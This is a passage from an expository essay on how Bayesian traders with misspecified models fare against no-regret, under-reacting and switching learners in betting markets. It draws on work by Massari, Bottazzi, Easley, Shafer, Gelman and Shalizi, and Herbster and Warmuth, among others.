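The first term is the loss from learning slowly, and the second is the loss from never converging. The two are equal when $\bar\alpha = \sqrt{\ln N/(NT)}$, which gives an upper bound of $2\sqrt{TN\ln N} + \ln N$. For two models and a million rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.0006 and the loss is at most about 2,400 units. In Massari's example, the actual loss would be about 60, compared with 4,500 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 20,000 under Bayes' rule.

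A trader that doesn't know how long the market will run can let $\alpha$ fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. The larger early values of $\alpha$ can drive a model's weight too close to zero, so Orseau and colleagues could not simply adapt their proof to this case. Instead, they move the weights slightly back toward their starting values each round. The main term of their upper bound on regret then rises by a factor of only $\sqrt2$.

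A Bayesian with a prior over all mixtures has regret of order $\ln T$, which is better still. Soft-Bayes is easier to compute, because its work per round grows only in proportion to the number of models. Orseau and colleagues know of no method with logarithmic regret that scales this well. But Soft-Bayes can match only the best mixture, so if every mixture is wrong, its regret against the best fixed bet still grows linearly.

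### Other ways to slow down

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that for a trader's bets to converge to the best mixture, $\alpha$ must shrink fast enough for the random movements to die out but slowly enough for the trader to keep learning. Both $1/t$ and $1/\sqrt t$ qualify. If $\alpha$ is constant, the weights keep fluctuating, and they gather around the best mixture only if $\alpha$ is small.

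Convergence can be extremely slow. In Massari's example, the trader's average error shrinks each round by a fraction of only about $0.08\,\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/t$, the error falls roughly like $t^{-0.08}$, so about a third of it remains after a million rounds. The trader loses hundreds of units over that time, while a trader who uses $\alpha = 1/\sqrt t$ loses about 40.

What the trader slows down also matters. A learner using generalized Bayes raises each model's probability for the observed state to a power below one before updating. This multiplies each change in the log-odds by that power. With a power of 0.2, the log-odds of 0.8 over 0.9 in the running example rise by 0.025 per round instead of 0.1255, but they still go to infinity. As Bervoets and colleagues point out, this learner ends up certain of the same model as an ordinary Bayesian.

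A learner can predict well and still have poor beliefs about which model is right. In an example from Bervoets and colleagues, a signal is high two thirds of the time in one condition and one third of the time in the other, but the learner thinks these figures are 90% and 10%. If the first condition holds, a Bayesian becomes certain of it. A learner whose $\alpha$ shrinks suitably ends up only 71% sure, because with that belief it predicts a high signal two thirds of the time. If the learner swaps the two percentages, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong condition, while the other learner still gives the right one a 29% chance.

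Strong under-reaction also hurts a trader who starts far from the truth and cares about the near future. Bottazzi and Giachini (2022), in *Strategically biased learning in market interactions*, simulated traders with the models 0.3 and 0.8, equal starting weights and a discount factor of 0.95. Strong under-reaction lowered a trader's average utility when the truth was 0.35 or 0.75, because its bets stayed far from the truth for a long time. It helped when the truth was 0.5, close to the opening bet of 0.55.

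They also let two traders choose in advance between Bayes' rule, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Each trader prefers to differ from the other, because it expects to profit from disagreement and two identical traders have nothing to trade. In equilibrium, one trader is Bayesian and the other uses $\alpha = 0.1$. The choice doesn't depend on the truth, because each trader calculates its expected profit from its own beliefs.

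### Under-reaction against a wider prior

An under-reacting trader whose short list of models includes the true one drives out a Bayesian whose prior covers all mixtures of those models. Massari proves this by comparing both traders with an ordinary Bayesian who uses the same short list. The ordinary Bayesian drives out the one with the wide prior, and the under-reacting trader never falls more than a constant factor behind the ordinary Bayesian.

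The result reverses when the truth is a mixture that isn't on the list. In Massari's example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7 loses about 1.5 units to the truth over 1,000 rounds. The under-reacting trader with $\alpha = 0.2$ loses about 4.5, so the Bayesian typically has 20 times as much wealth. The Bayesian's lead keeps growing because its total loss grows like $\tfrac12\ln T$, while the other trader's grows in proportion to $T$.

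### Four learning rules in one market

Bottazzi and colleagues put four traders with the same two wrong models into one market. One model assigns state 1 a probability of 0.3, and the other assigns it 0.8. All four start with equal resources and equal weights on the models, and they all have log utility and the same patience.

- The Bayesian updates by Bayes' rule.
- The under-reacting trader uses $\alpha = 0.35$. (Bottazzi and colleagues write $\lambda = 1-\alpha$ for the weight on the old beliefs, so their value is 0.65.)
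- The moving-average trader bets the average of the under-reacting trader's last ten predictions.
- The one-round-memory trader applies Bayes' rule to its starting weights and the latest state, and forgets everything earlier. It bets 0.664 on state 1 if state 1 has just occurred and 0.411 if state 2 has.

The states are independent in the first two simulations and follow a Markov chain in the other three. For the two traders whose average losses can be calculated exactly, the table also gives those losses, relative to a trader who knows the true probabilities in every round.

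| Chance of state 1 after state 1 | Chance of state 1 after state 2 | Who keeps the wealth | Bayesian's loss per round | One-round-memory trader's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Moving-average trader | 0.105 | 0.034 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | All except the one-round-memory trader | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | Moving-average trader | 0.257 | 0.391 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | One-round-memory trader | 0.199 | 0.107 |
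| 0.35 | 0.20 | All except the one-round-memory trader | 0.021 | 0.125 |

When the truth is 0.6, a mixture of the two models is exactly right. The Bayesian settles on 0.8 and loses its wealth faster than any other trader. The one-round-memory trader does better because it always mixes the two models. The under-reacting trader loses wealth more slowly than either of them, but it still vanishes. It would have driven out the Bayesian if the two had been alone in the market.

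The moving-average trader wins by smoothing out the under-reacting trader's fluctuations. When the states are independent, Bottazzi and colleagues prove that betting on the average of several predictions loses less than those predictions lose on average. This advantage disappears if the predictions stop fluctuating, as they do when the true probability is 0.25, which is outside the models' range. The Bayesian, the under-reacting trader and the moving-average trader then all settle on 0.3 and each keeps a share of the wealth, though any no-regret learner would take all of it from them.

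### Why no rule is always best

When the states follow a Markov chain, the loss of any fixed bet is its relative entropy from the long-run frequencies of the states, plus the loss from ignoring the previous state, which is the same for every fixed bet. A trader who settles on a model or a mixture of models can reduce only the first part. A trader whose bet keeps changing can also reduce the second, but only if the changes track how the previous state affects the probabilities of the next one.

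In the fourth simulation, each state tends to repeat, so the one-round-memory trader is right to bet more on state 1 after seeing it. It owns nearly all the wealth within 100 rounds. In the third simulation, the states tend to alternate, and the same habit makes the trader bet 0.664 on state 1 after seeing state 1, when the true chance is 0.15. The under-reacting trader's bets also move the wrong way after each state, so averaging them helps.

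Sometimes bets that move moderately do best. Bottazzi and colleagues found that the under-reacting trader was the most accurate of the four when state 1 followed state 1 with a probability of about 0.8 and followed state 2 with a probability of about 0.6. Its bets stayed close to the long-run frequencies but moved enough to gain something from the pattern.

Even the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor would lose its wealth in the fourth simulation. State 1 occurs in 37.5% of rounds in the long run, so its bet approaches 0.375, which loses 0.187 per round. The one-round-memory trader loses only 0.107 per round, even though both its models are wrong.

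Who survives depends as much on the traders' models as on the process that generates the states. Antico, Bottazzi and Giachini (2022), in *On the evolutionary stability of the sentiment investor*, study the reverse mistake, in which the states are independent but the traders model them as Markov chains. In one model the last state usually repeats, and in the other it usually changes. A Bayesian, who settles on one model, competes with a "sentiment investor" from behavioural finance, who keeps switching emphasis between the two.

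In one version, the sentiment investor starts every round with the same weights on the two models and updates them only on whether the last state repeated. Suppose those weights are 75% on the first model and 25% on the second, and each state occurs half the time. If the models give a state probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 of repeating, the sentiment investor loses 0.027 per round and the Bayesian loses 0.087, so the Bayesian vanishes. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, the losses are 0.078 and 0.020, and the sentiment investor vanishes. The learning rules are the same in both cases, but the sentiment investor's mixtures of the two models predict well only with the first pair.

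### Surviving by imitation

A trader can survive under any of these conditions by learning from the other traders instead of from its own models. Bottazzi and colleagues consider a trader who treats every other trader as a model, gives each a positive prior weight, and applies Bayes' rule to their predictions. If this trader starts with the same wealth as trader $i$ and gives trader $i$ a prior weight of $v_i$, it always has at least $v_i$ times trader $i$'s wealth. It therefore keeps up with the most successful trader, whoever that is.

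Suppose the imitator joins the four traders above, all five start with equal wealth, and the imitator gives each of the others a weight of one quarter. In the betting market, its wealth after every round is then the average of theirs, so it owns exactly a fifth of the total. Its bets match the market prices, so it is in effect holding cash.

Survival of this kind requires information about the other traders but no knowledge of the states. Bottazzi and colleagues note that the imitator must know how all the other traders learn. In the betting market, the imitator with equal weights could simply copy the prices. It adds no information to them, so their accuracy still depends on the other traders.

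## Is a Bayesian with a wrong prior irrational?

After 1,000 rounds of the running example, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor typically has about 130 billion times as much wealth as the Bayesian with the models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Yet the Bayesian applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout and never placed a bet that looked bad by its own beliefs. Whether it is irrational depends on what rationality requires beyond consistency.

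### What the Bayesian expects

Suppose the Bayesian gives state $s$ probability $b_s$ and bets that fraction of its wealth on it, while a rival bets a fraction $a_s$. If state $s$ occurs, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Bayesian's is multiplied by $a_s/b_s$. Under the Bayesian's own probabilities, the expected factor is $\sum_s b_s (a_s/b_s) = 1$, just as it was for the odds of a wrong model against the truth. The Bayesian therefore expects the ratio to stay the same whatever the rival does, which makes the ratio a martingale under its beliefs. It also expects the logarithm of the ratio to fall. Once it is certain of 0.8, it expects to gain 0.0257 of log-wealth per round on a rival who bets 0.7, but it actually loses 0.0282 on average.

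Now let the ratio start at 1, and imagine an investor who owns a claim worth the ratio and sells it as soon as it reaches some value $c$. Selling at the current value doesn't change what the investor can expect to have, so by the Bayesian's probabilities the investor's expected holdings are still 1 after any number of rounds. The holdings are at least $c$ if the ratio has reached $c$, and they are never negative. Therefore

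$$c \cdot \Pr(\text{the ratio ever reaches } c) \le 1$$

Before the market opens, the Bayesian assigns a probability of at most one in a thousand to a particular rival's wealth ever growing a thousandfold relative to the Bayesian's. This bound is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

If the states occur in their true proportions, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor achieves this by about round 320. By then the Bayesian considers 0.8 more than $10^{17}$ times as likely as 0.9. It still gives its rival at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining another thousandfold, which happens by about round 570.

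The rival's gain is evidence against every model in the prior. The Bayesian gave the 0.8 model a third of its capital, so if the rival's wealth grows a thousandfold relative to the Bayesian's, it grows at least 333-fold relative to that of a trader who bet 0.8 throughout. If 0.8 were the true probability, the chance of this ever happening would be at most 0.3%. The same holds for the other two models.

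Bayes' rule can't use this evidence because it only compares the models on the trader's list with each other. If the trader had given 1% probability to the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's predictions and 99% to its list, a thousandfold gain by that rule relative to the list would have raised the odds in the rule's favor from 1:99 to about 10:1. An initial probability of zero stays at zero however large the gain.

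### Testing by betting

Statisticians have turned this argument into a method. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposes that anyone who doubts a probability distribution should bet against it at the odds it implies. The factor by which the doubter multiplies the money risked measures the evidence against the distribution. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention, while 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

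In one of his examples, a weather forecaster decides each day on a whim what to forecast. A critic starts with one dollar, which can be play money, and bets against the forecasts, never risking more than the critic has. The critic needs no prior. If the critic has $1,000 after a year or two, the winnings are convincing evidence against the forecaster, even though nobody planned the sequence of bets in advance.

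Shafer shows that the factor is always a likelihood ratio. Any bet that cannot lose more than its stake corresponds to an alternative distribution, and the payoff is the probability this alternative gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the tested distribution gave it. In the market, the alternative is the distribution implied by the rival's bets.

The critic can also check the result after every round and stop at any time, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever rejecting a true model. With an ordinary 5% significance test, a critic who kept testing as data came in would eventually reject even a true model. Giuffrida and colleagues describe a related advantage of e-values, which are nonnegative quantities with an expected value of at most one under every distribution being tested. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive studies, even if they decided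 to run the later studies because of the earlier results.

However, the critic must choose the bets before seeing the outcomes. If a thousand rivals bet against a Bayesian, one of them may well gain a thousandfold by luck. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 factors, paying $1 each time for a chance to win $20. If only the last test succeeds, the scientist has paid $20 and got $20 back, so the tests together provide no evidence. The market contest meets this requirement because the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule was fixed before the first round.

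### What consistency requires

The standard defence of Bayesian reasoning comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they assigned probabilities to the possible states of the world and maximised expected utility. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that these axioms require only that decisions be consistent with each other. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette can satisfy all of them even if their probabilities are far from the wheel's actual frequencies.

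A common test of consistency is whether an agent would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Bayesian in the running example passes this test. It loses because state 1 occurs 70% of the time, and the same bets would do very well if state 1 occurred 80% of the time.

Consistency does not distinguish the Bayesian from its rivals either. Suppose a trader's rule sets a positive bet on each state after each possible history. Multiplying the bets along a history gives that history a probability, and together these probabilities define a distribution over all infinite sequences of states. The trader's bets are the conditional probabilities of this distribution, so the under-reacting trader is also a Bayesian with some prior over sequences. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996)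 similarly describe Bayes' rule as a translation between a prior over whole sequences and a separate forecast for each history, and argue that, seen this way, it does much less to produce learning than it appears to.

According to Binmore, Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world. In a small world, a person can consider in advance every piece of information that might arrive and decide how to respond to it. Savage expected people to ask, before settling on a prior, what they would believe after various possible observations, and to revise their initial judgments if they didn't like the answers.

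The betting market is simple enough for Savage's procedure. Before the first round, a trader considering the models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 could ask what it would bet if state 1 occurred in 700 of the first 1,000 rounds. With its prior, it would bet 0.8. A trader who found that absurd would change the prior, so the procedure could have prevented the problem. But it depends on the trader's judgment, which the axioms don't describe. Binmore also argues that the procedure is impossible in science, where nobody can list the observations that future theories will have to explain.

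### When Bayesians learn to predict

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who see the same data eventually agree about the whole future, under a condition called absolute continuity. If the second Bayesian gives positive probability to every event that the first considers possible, then the first is certain that their predictions will merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the theorem and its proof. If the first Bayesian's distribution is the truth, the second therefore learns to predict.

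The Bayesian in the running example violates the condition. The long-run frequency of state 1 is certain to be 0.7, and the Bayesian gives this event probability zero, although it gives every finite sequence of states a positive probability.

Miller and Sanchirico prove the theorem using bets. Whenever two people disagree, they can make a bet that both expect to win. Suppose one trader is certain that state 1 has probability 0.8, and another is certain that it has probability 0.7. If the second pays the first \$5 when state 1 occurs and receives \$15 when state 2 occurs, each expects to gain a dollar per round. If they repeat the bet forever, each is certain of averaging a dollar per round. Since one trader's gain is the other's loss, each assigns probability zero to the outcome the other is certain of. Lasting disagreement therefore violates absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico conclude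 that the condition is far more restrictive than it looks. If the Bayesian who is supposed to learn is certain what value a statistic will settle at, the condition requires the other to be certain of the same value already.

Absolute continuity, the theorem's condition, is also the condition for a Bayesian to survive in the market against a trader who knows the truth. The proof in QuantEcon tracks the ratio of the probabilities that two distributions gave to the data so far. If these are the truth and the Bayesian's distribution, the ratio is the wealth of a trader who bets the truth relative to the Bayesian's wealth. Under absolute continuity, the ratio converges to a finite number, so the Bayesian survives. Conversely, if an event has probability $p$ under the truth and the ratio never exceeds $c$ when it occurs, the Bayesian must give it a probability of at least $p/c$.

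Even the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor fails this condition. Its prior covers every long-run frequency but gives each exact value, including 0.7, probability zero. Its forecasts for the next round still converge to 0.7. QuantEcon illustrates the same point with two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially forecasts 11% heads and the other 89%. Their forecasts converge, but explaining why requires a different theorem.

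Kalai and Lehrer (1993) applied merging to repeated games in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They assume that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it puts positive probability on the strategy the opponent actually uses. The players then learn to predict each other and eventually play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

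A grain of truth is harder to guarantee in a game than in the betting market, because the opponent is also choosing a best response to its own beliefs. Miller and Sanchirico cite John Nachbar's 1996 result that the best responses to a countable set of strategies need not belong to that set. So a player can consider a long list of strategies and still leave out the one that a rational opponent would choose. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which rational players who don't know each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict their opponents, even approximately.

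### Checking the model from outside

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) distinguish the scientist from what they call the Bayesian agent, a fictional reasoner that learns only by conditioning and is often approximated in software. The agent is certain that one of its models is exactly true, while the scientist usually knows that none of them is. Even when the truth is outside its prior, the agent assigns probability zero to data that would keep it from finding the truth.

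The scientist therefore has to check the agent's work. Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. After 1,000 rounds, the Bayesian in the running example would simulate about 800 occurrences of state 1, with a standard deviation of about 13. The real number is about 700. Under the model 0.8, the probability of a count that low is less than one in ten trillion.

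In their research on American elections, Gelman and his colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that this model didn't fit. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that the gap in how rich and poor people voted was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

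Gelman and Shalizi reject adding a "none of the above" hypothesis to the prior as a small technical fix. Such a hypothesis must assign the data some probability, and the choice of that probability can change the posterior substantially. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is a natural choice in a market with two states, but a social scientist has no equally obvious candidate.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checking is essential but argues that it can be Bayesian. He recommends adding the suspected pattern to the model and estimating it with Bayesian methods. In his example, he fits a straight line to 50 points that come from a curve. A test for curvature with no specified alternative gives a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. When he adds a curvature term to the model, its estimate is clearly above zero.

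This makes the test sharper, but Kruschke got the idea of adding the term from seeing the curve in a graph, not from Bayes' rule. He suggests that perception may itself be Bayesian inference over a vast library of patterns. If so, the analyst's real prior was the whole library, and the straight line was only a convenient part of it.

Model checking also helps a trader less than a scientist. A scientist who finds a better model can reanalyse all the old data. A trader that adds 0.7 to its list after round 1,000 will bet well from then on, but it can't recover what it has lost. It needs a rule for acting on the evidence while it still has money.

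### Hedging against one's own models

Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that updates its models by Bayes' rule but trusts them less as they explain the data worse. It evaluates an action $a$ under a model $\theta$ by

$$\min_{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_{r}[u(a)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_s r_s \ln\frac{r_s}{\theta_s}\right)$$

and averages the result over its models. Here $u$ is the payoff and $r$ is any distribution over the states. The agent imagines an opponent who can replace the model with a worse distribution but pays a penalty for moving far from it. A higher $\lambda$ makes the penalty smaller and the agent more cautious.

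Lanzani sets $\lambda$ by comparing how well the agent's best model fits the data with how well the best distribution in a broader set does. The value of $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two, divided by the number of rounds and by a constant $c$. If the broader set contains every distribution over the states, this logarithm is the regret of the best model in hindsight, so in the running example $\lambda$ tends to $0.0282/c$.

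Suppose other traders keep the prices at 0.7 and 0.3. Holding cash would then be safe, but the ordinary Bayesian loses 0.0282 per round by betting 0.8. For an agent with logarithmic utility, solving Lanzani's criterion gives bets proportional to

$$\theta_s^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, p_s^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

which lie between the model and the prices. With $c = 0.01$, $\lambda$ settles at about 2.8. The agent bets about 0.729 and loses only 0.002 per round. If its closest model were 0.71, $\lambda$ would be about 0.024 and the agent would hardly hedge at all.

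Lanzani proves that for any decision problem and any tolerance, some $c$ gives the agent two properties. Its long-run average payoff is at most the tolerance below what it could have guaranteed against every outcome, and it loses almost nothing by hedging when its models are nearly right. An ordinary Bayesian lacks the first property in many problems. An agent whose caution always grows much faster or much more slowly than Lanzani's rule lacks one of the two in some problems. But even a small loss per round adds up linearly, so in the example the hedging agent would also vanish, though about 14 times more slowly.

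### Doing without realizability

In agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoners, realizability is the assumption that the truth is in the prior. It is especially doubtful for a reasoner that is part of the world it models, because a complete model of that world would have to include the reasoner. Researchers have proposed two theories to weaken the assumption.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and treats these probabilities as prices at which others can trade. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains against it while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore converge to limits that are consistent with logic. If 70% of the statements in a sequence are true, and no efficient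 test finds a pattern in which ones are true, the prices of later statements approach 0.7.

The Bayesian in the running example fails this standard, because the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor can stake one unit at the Bayesian's odds and win without limit. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule also fails, because a trader who always bets 0.7 gains on it forever. A logical inductor meets the standard without assuming that any trader has a correct model. But the guarantee only rules out unlimited gains, so a trader may still win an enormous amount. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

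Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing work on infra-Bayesianism in 2020. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected payoff in the worst case. If the true distribution belongs to one of the sets in its prior, and the agent can learn which set it is without making irreversible mistakes, its long-run payoff is at least what it could have guaranteed by knowing that set from the start.

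For example, a trader might assume only that the probability of state 1 is always between 0.65 and 0.75. If the price is in this range, the trader holds cash. If the price is 0.8, the trader bets 0.75, which guarantees an expected gain of at least 0.0074 per round. When the true probability is 0.7, the expected gain is 0.0218, compared with 0.0282 for a trader who knows that probability.

This trader also survives against any competitors who can't foresee the states. As long as the true probability stays in the range, the expected change in the logarithm of its wealth share is never negative. That logarithm can't rise above zero, so by the martingale convergence theorem it settles at a finite value. The trader survives without learning that the probability is 0.7, because it follows the prices whenever it has no reason to disagree. If the range were 0.75 to 0.85, which excludes the true probability,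 the logarithm would fall by about 0.006 per round on average at a price of 0.7.

### False belief or irrationality?

Easley and colleagues note that the literature on market selection defines a rational trader as one that has a statistically correct model and makes the best choices given it. By this definition, the Bayesian with a wrong prior is irrational simply because its model is wrong. Easley and colleagues add that no-regret learning then counts as a form of bounded rationality, even though the no-regret learner ends up with the money.

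Wealth is a poor test of whether beliefs are reasonable. Suppose 99 traders each pick a different probability from 0.01 to 0.99 and always bet according to it, without looking at the data. If the true probability is 0.7, the trader who picked 0.70 takes all the wealth, including that of any Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor in the market. That trader was lucky, because it would have kept betting on any other number it had picked. A trader who knows the true probability can also lose everything if it is less patient than its rivals.

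The Bayesian's losses alone don't show that it is irrational. At the start, 0.8 may have been a sensible guess. Its behaviour is harder to defend after round 320, when it has the same data as the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor and still treats its list of models as complete.

If the trader is certain that the list is complete, continuing to bet 0.8 is consistent, and its mistake is being certain of something it had no way of knowing. If it has any doubt, the three-model prior doesn't describe its beliefs, so it isn't betting according to them. Few people who use such models are certain that their list is complete. Gelman and Shalizi point out that most statisticians don't believe their models are true, so their honest prior probability for the entire list is close to zero rather than one.

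## Can Bayesian updating be made safe without losing its speed?

A Bayesian trader can insure against a wrong list of models by giving half of its starting capital to a no-regret learner. This costs at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 units of log-wealth, and the trader's expected regret stays constant, like a Bayesian's, if the list is right. Easley and colleagues also propose adding a little weight to every model after each update, which helps when the truth moves from one listed model to another. Their other proposal is to follow the Bayesian until the Bayesian falls too far behind a no-regret learner, which helps when the list leaves out the truth.

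### When the truth changes

A Bayesian can suffer linear losses even if its list of models includes every distribution that ever generates the states. Suppose it has two models, one that gives state 1 a probability of 3/4 and another that gives it 1/4. The true probability is 3/4 for the first 2,000 rounds and 1/4 for the next 1,000.

Each occurrence of state 1 raises the log-odds of the 3/4 model by $\ln 3$, and each occurrence of state 2 lowers them by the same amount. Over the first 2,000 rounds, the log-odds rise by 0.549 per round on average, to about 1,099. After the change they fall at the same rate, so the Bayesian would need another 2,000 rounds to become undecided again. The market closes after 1,000, when the log-odds are still about 549 in favour of the old model. The Bayesian has spent those 1,000 rounds betting 3/4 on a state with probability 1/4, and ends with about 549 less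 log-wealth than a trader who knew both probabilities and the date of the change.

With $T$ rounds and a reversal after two thirds of them, the expected final log-odds are

$$\frac{T}{3}\ln 3 - \frac{T}{6}\ln 3 = \frac{T}{6}\ln 3$$

and the loss is about the same amount, or $0.18\,T$. Easley and colleagues use this case to prove that a single change can cost linear regret. (Their appendix doesn't reverse the direction of the evidence after the change, which gives final log-odds of $\tfrac{T}{2}\ln 3$, and it has a plus sign in a relative entropy where there should be a minus. Their lower bound on the loss, $T/23$, is still correct.)

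An ordinary no-regret learner also has linear losses here, because its guarantee compares it only with fixed bets. State 1 occurs in about 58% of rounds, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor does almost as well as a trader who bets 0.58 throughout. That leaves it about 355 units behind the trader who knew about the change.

### Keeping every model alive

The robust update of Easley and colleagues starts with equal weights on $K$ models. After round $t$ it applies Bayes' rule to get tentative weights $\tilde\lambda^k$, adds $1/t^2$ to each, and rescales:

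$$\lambda^k_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tilde\lambda^k + t^{-2}}{1 + K t^{-2}}$$

No weight can then fall much below $1/t^2$, so after 2,000 rounds the 1/4 model still has a weight of at least about one in four million. Once the truth changes, its weight matches the 3/4 model's in about 28 rounds instead of 2,000.

Easley and colleagues prove that if the truth never changes, this learner's regret stays below a constant with high probability. If there are $n$ phases and the truth in each is one of the listed models, the regret is of order $n \ln T$ relative to a trader who knows the phases in advance.

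The picture of a Bayesian as a fund gives a short proof, and the bound then holds on every sequence of states. Adding $1/t^2$ to each weight and rescaling moves capital from models that have a lot to models that have little. Since no tentative weight exceeds one, a model keeps at least a fraction

$$\frac{1+t^{-2}}{1+Kt^{-2}}$$

of its capital. The sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds is finite, so the product of these fractions never reaches zero. With three models it stays above 0.173. Each model starts with a third of the capital, so the fund always has at least 5.8% of what its best model would have earned alone. In log-wealth, it trails that model by at most 2.85 units, compared with 1.10 for an ordinary Bayesian.

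If the true model changes after round $t$, this adds at most $\ln(t^2+K)$ to the loss, because by then the new model has received at least $1/(t^2+K)$ of the fund's capital. In the 3,000-round example, the total loss is at most 17 units, compared with 549 for the ordinary Bayesian.

(The published proof takes a different route. It argues that, with high probability, every wrong model's weight stays below $t^{-4/3}$ from some round on. That is too strong, because runs of unlikely states keep lifting the weight above this level. The theorem doesn't need it.)

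The typical weight of a wrong model now falls only like $1/t^2$ instead of exponentially. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) finds a similar slowdown in a different problem, where a decision-maker guards against the possibility that its data are almost uninformative. The decision-maker still learns the truth from informative data, but more slowly than exponentially. In the betting market the slowdown does little harm, because a learner with a small weight $w$ on a wrong model loses only about a constant times $w^2$ per round.

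### An old algorithm with a new switching rate

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied almost the same rule, called fixed share. It combines the predictions of several experts, here the models. After each Bayesian update, every expert gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and the total is divided equally among all of them. The aim is to do nearly as well as someone who splits the data into segments and picks an expert for each one in hindsight, a comparison described in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010). The robust update is fixed share with a falling rate, $\alpha_t = K/(t^2+K)$.

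*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* shows that fixed share is exact Bayesian updating with a prior over sequences of experts. The learner believes that one expert is right in each round, and that between rounds the right expert is redrawn at random with probability $\alpha$. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case $\alpha = 0$.

How fast $\alpha$ falls decides whether the learner can survive against a trader who knows an unchanging truth:

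- A constant rate costs something in every round. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the cost can reach 1,000 units over a million rounds.
- A rate of $1/t$ lets the cost grow like $\ln T$ even if the truth never changes, so the learner still vanishes.
- If the rates have a finite sum, as $1/t^2$ does, the cost is bounded.

With rates of $1/t$, the learner is certain that the truth will never stop changing. To survive in a market where the truth does stop changing, the learner needs a prior that gives this some probability. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* makes this point and proves a constant bound for a family of rates with a finite sum, so it anticipates the theorem on the robust update by more than a decade. The bound depends on when the last change happened, not on how long the market runs afterwards.

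The same paper traces its rule to the switch distribution of *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008), a prior over ways of moving between models. That distribution was designed for a different problem. A simple model often predicts better on small samples and a complex one on larger samples, but an ordinary posterior reacts slowly when the better model changes. *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses a version where the prior probability of a switch at time $t$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, which decreases at the same rate as the additions in the robust update.

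The robust update adds $1/t^2$ to every model's weight, so the learner can fall further behind the best model when the list is long. With 100 models, it can trail by 31 units, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary Bayesian. Adding $1/(Kt^2)$ instead, where $K$ is the number of models, would reduce this gap to 5.9, but the gap could then grow by another $\ln K$, or 4.6, each time the truth changes.

None of these rules helps if the true model is not on the learner's list. In the running example, the robust update settles on 0.8, just as the ordinary Bayesian update does.

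### Switching to a no-regret learner

For a wrong list, Easley and colleagues propose running a no-regret learner on paper alongside the Bayesian. Let $D_t$ be the log-wealth the no-regret learner would have gained on the Bayesian after $t$ rounds. The trader follows the Bayesian until $D_t$ reaches

$$b_t = L\sqrt{2t \ln\frac{\pi^2t^2}{6\,\delta\,\lambda_{\min}}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac1\Delta$$

and then follows the no-regret learner for good. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest bet that either learner ever places on a state, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest prior weight, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of leaving a Bayesian whose list is right. For a market of $T$ rounds they set $\delta = 1/T$.

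If the true model is on the list, the trader switches with probability at most $1/T$, and its expected regret exceeds the Bayesian's by at most $L$. On any sequence of states, its regret exceeds the no-regret learner's by at most $b_T + L$. Since $b_T$ grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$, the trader's regret per round goes to zero even if every model is wrong.

This protection comes very late. In the running example, with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule as the fallback, bets of at least 0.1, equal prior weights and a million rounds, the Bayesian falls behind by about 0.0282 per round, and the gap reaches the threshold only after about 560,000 rounds. By then the gap is about 15,800 units, so the trader has one part in $10^{6850}$ of what the fallback would have earned. In a market lasting fewer than about 550,000 rounds, the trader would typically never switch. With 0.71 in place of 0.8,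 the market would have to last about 13 billion rounds for the trader to switch.

The threshold is so high because the proof treats $D_t$ like the winnings in a fair game with stakes of up to $L$ per round. Luck alone can move such winnings by an amount of order $\sqrt t$. But when the list is right, $D_t$ can rise much less.

### A threshold that hardly grows

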